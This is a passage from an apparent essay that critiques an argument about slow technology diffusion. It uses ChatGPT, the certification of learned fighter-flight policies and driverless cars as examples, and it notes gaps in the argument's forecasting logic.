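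The examples are also selective. ChatGPT spread within months because people already owned the devices it ran on. A policy for a fighter is partly similar, because an air force that has aircraft with suitable computers and sensors can install a new policy on all of them, and the developer has only one customer to persuade. But the air force still has to certify the policy, and nobody has yet certified a learned policy on which safe flight depends. The deployment argument will have been too pessimistic about military aircraft if the US Air Force or Saab puts such policies into regular service before 2030, and about right if the policies remain on test aircraft.

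The argument doesn't apply to many questions. The 40 years that electric motors took to spread don't help predict when a program will first beat a pilot in a real fighter, because that question is about a demonstration, not widespread use. Narayanan's conclusion also has a gap, because preparing for a technology while it spreads still requires a forecast that it will spread. Another reader of his essay asked how anyone can know which technologies are sure to arrive, given that investors had recently been giving up on driverless cars.
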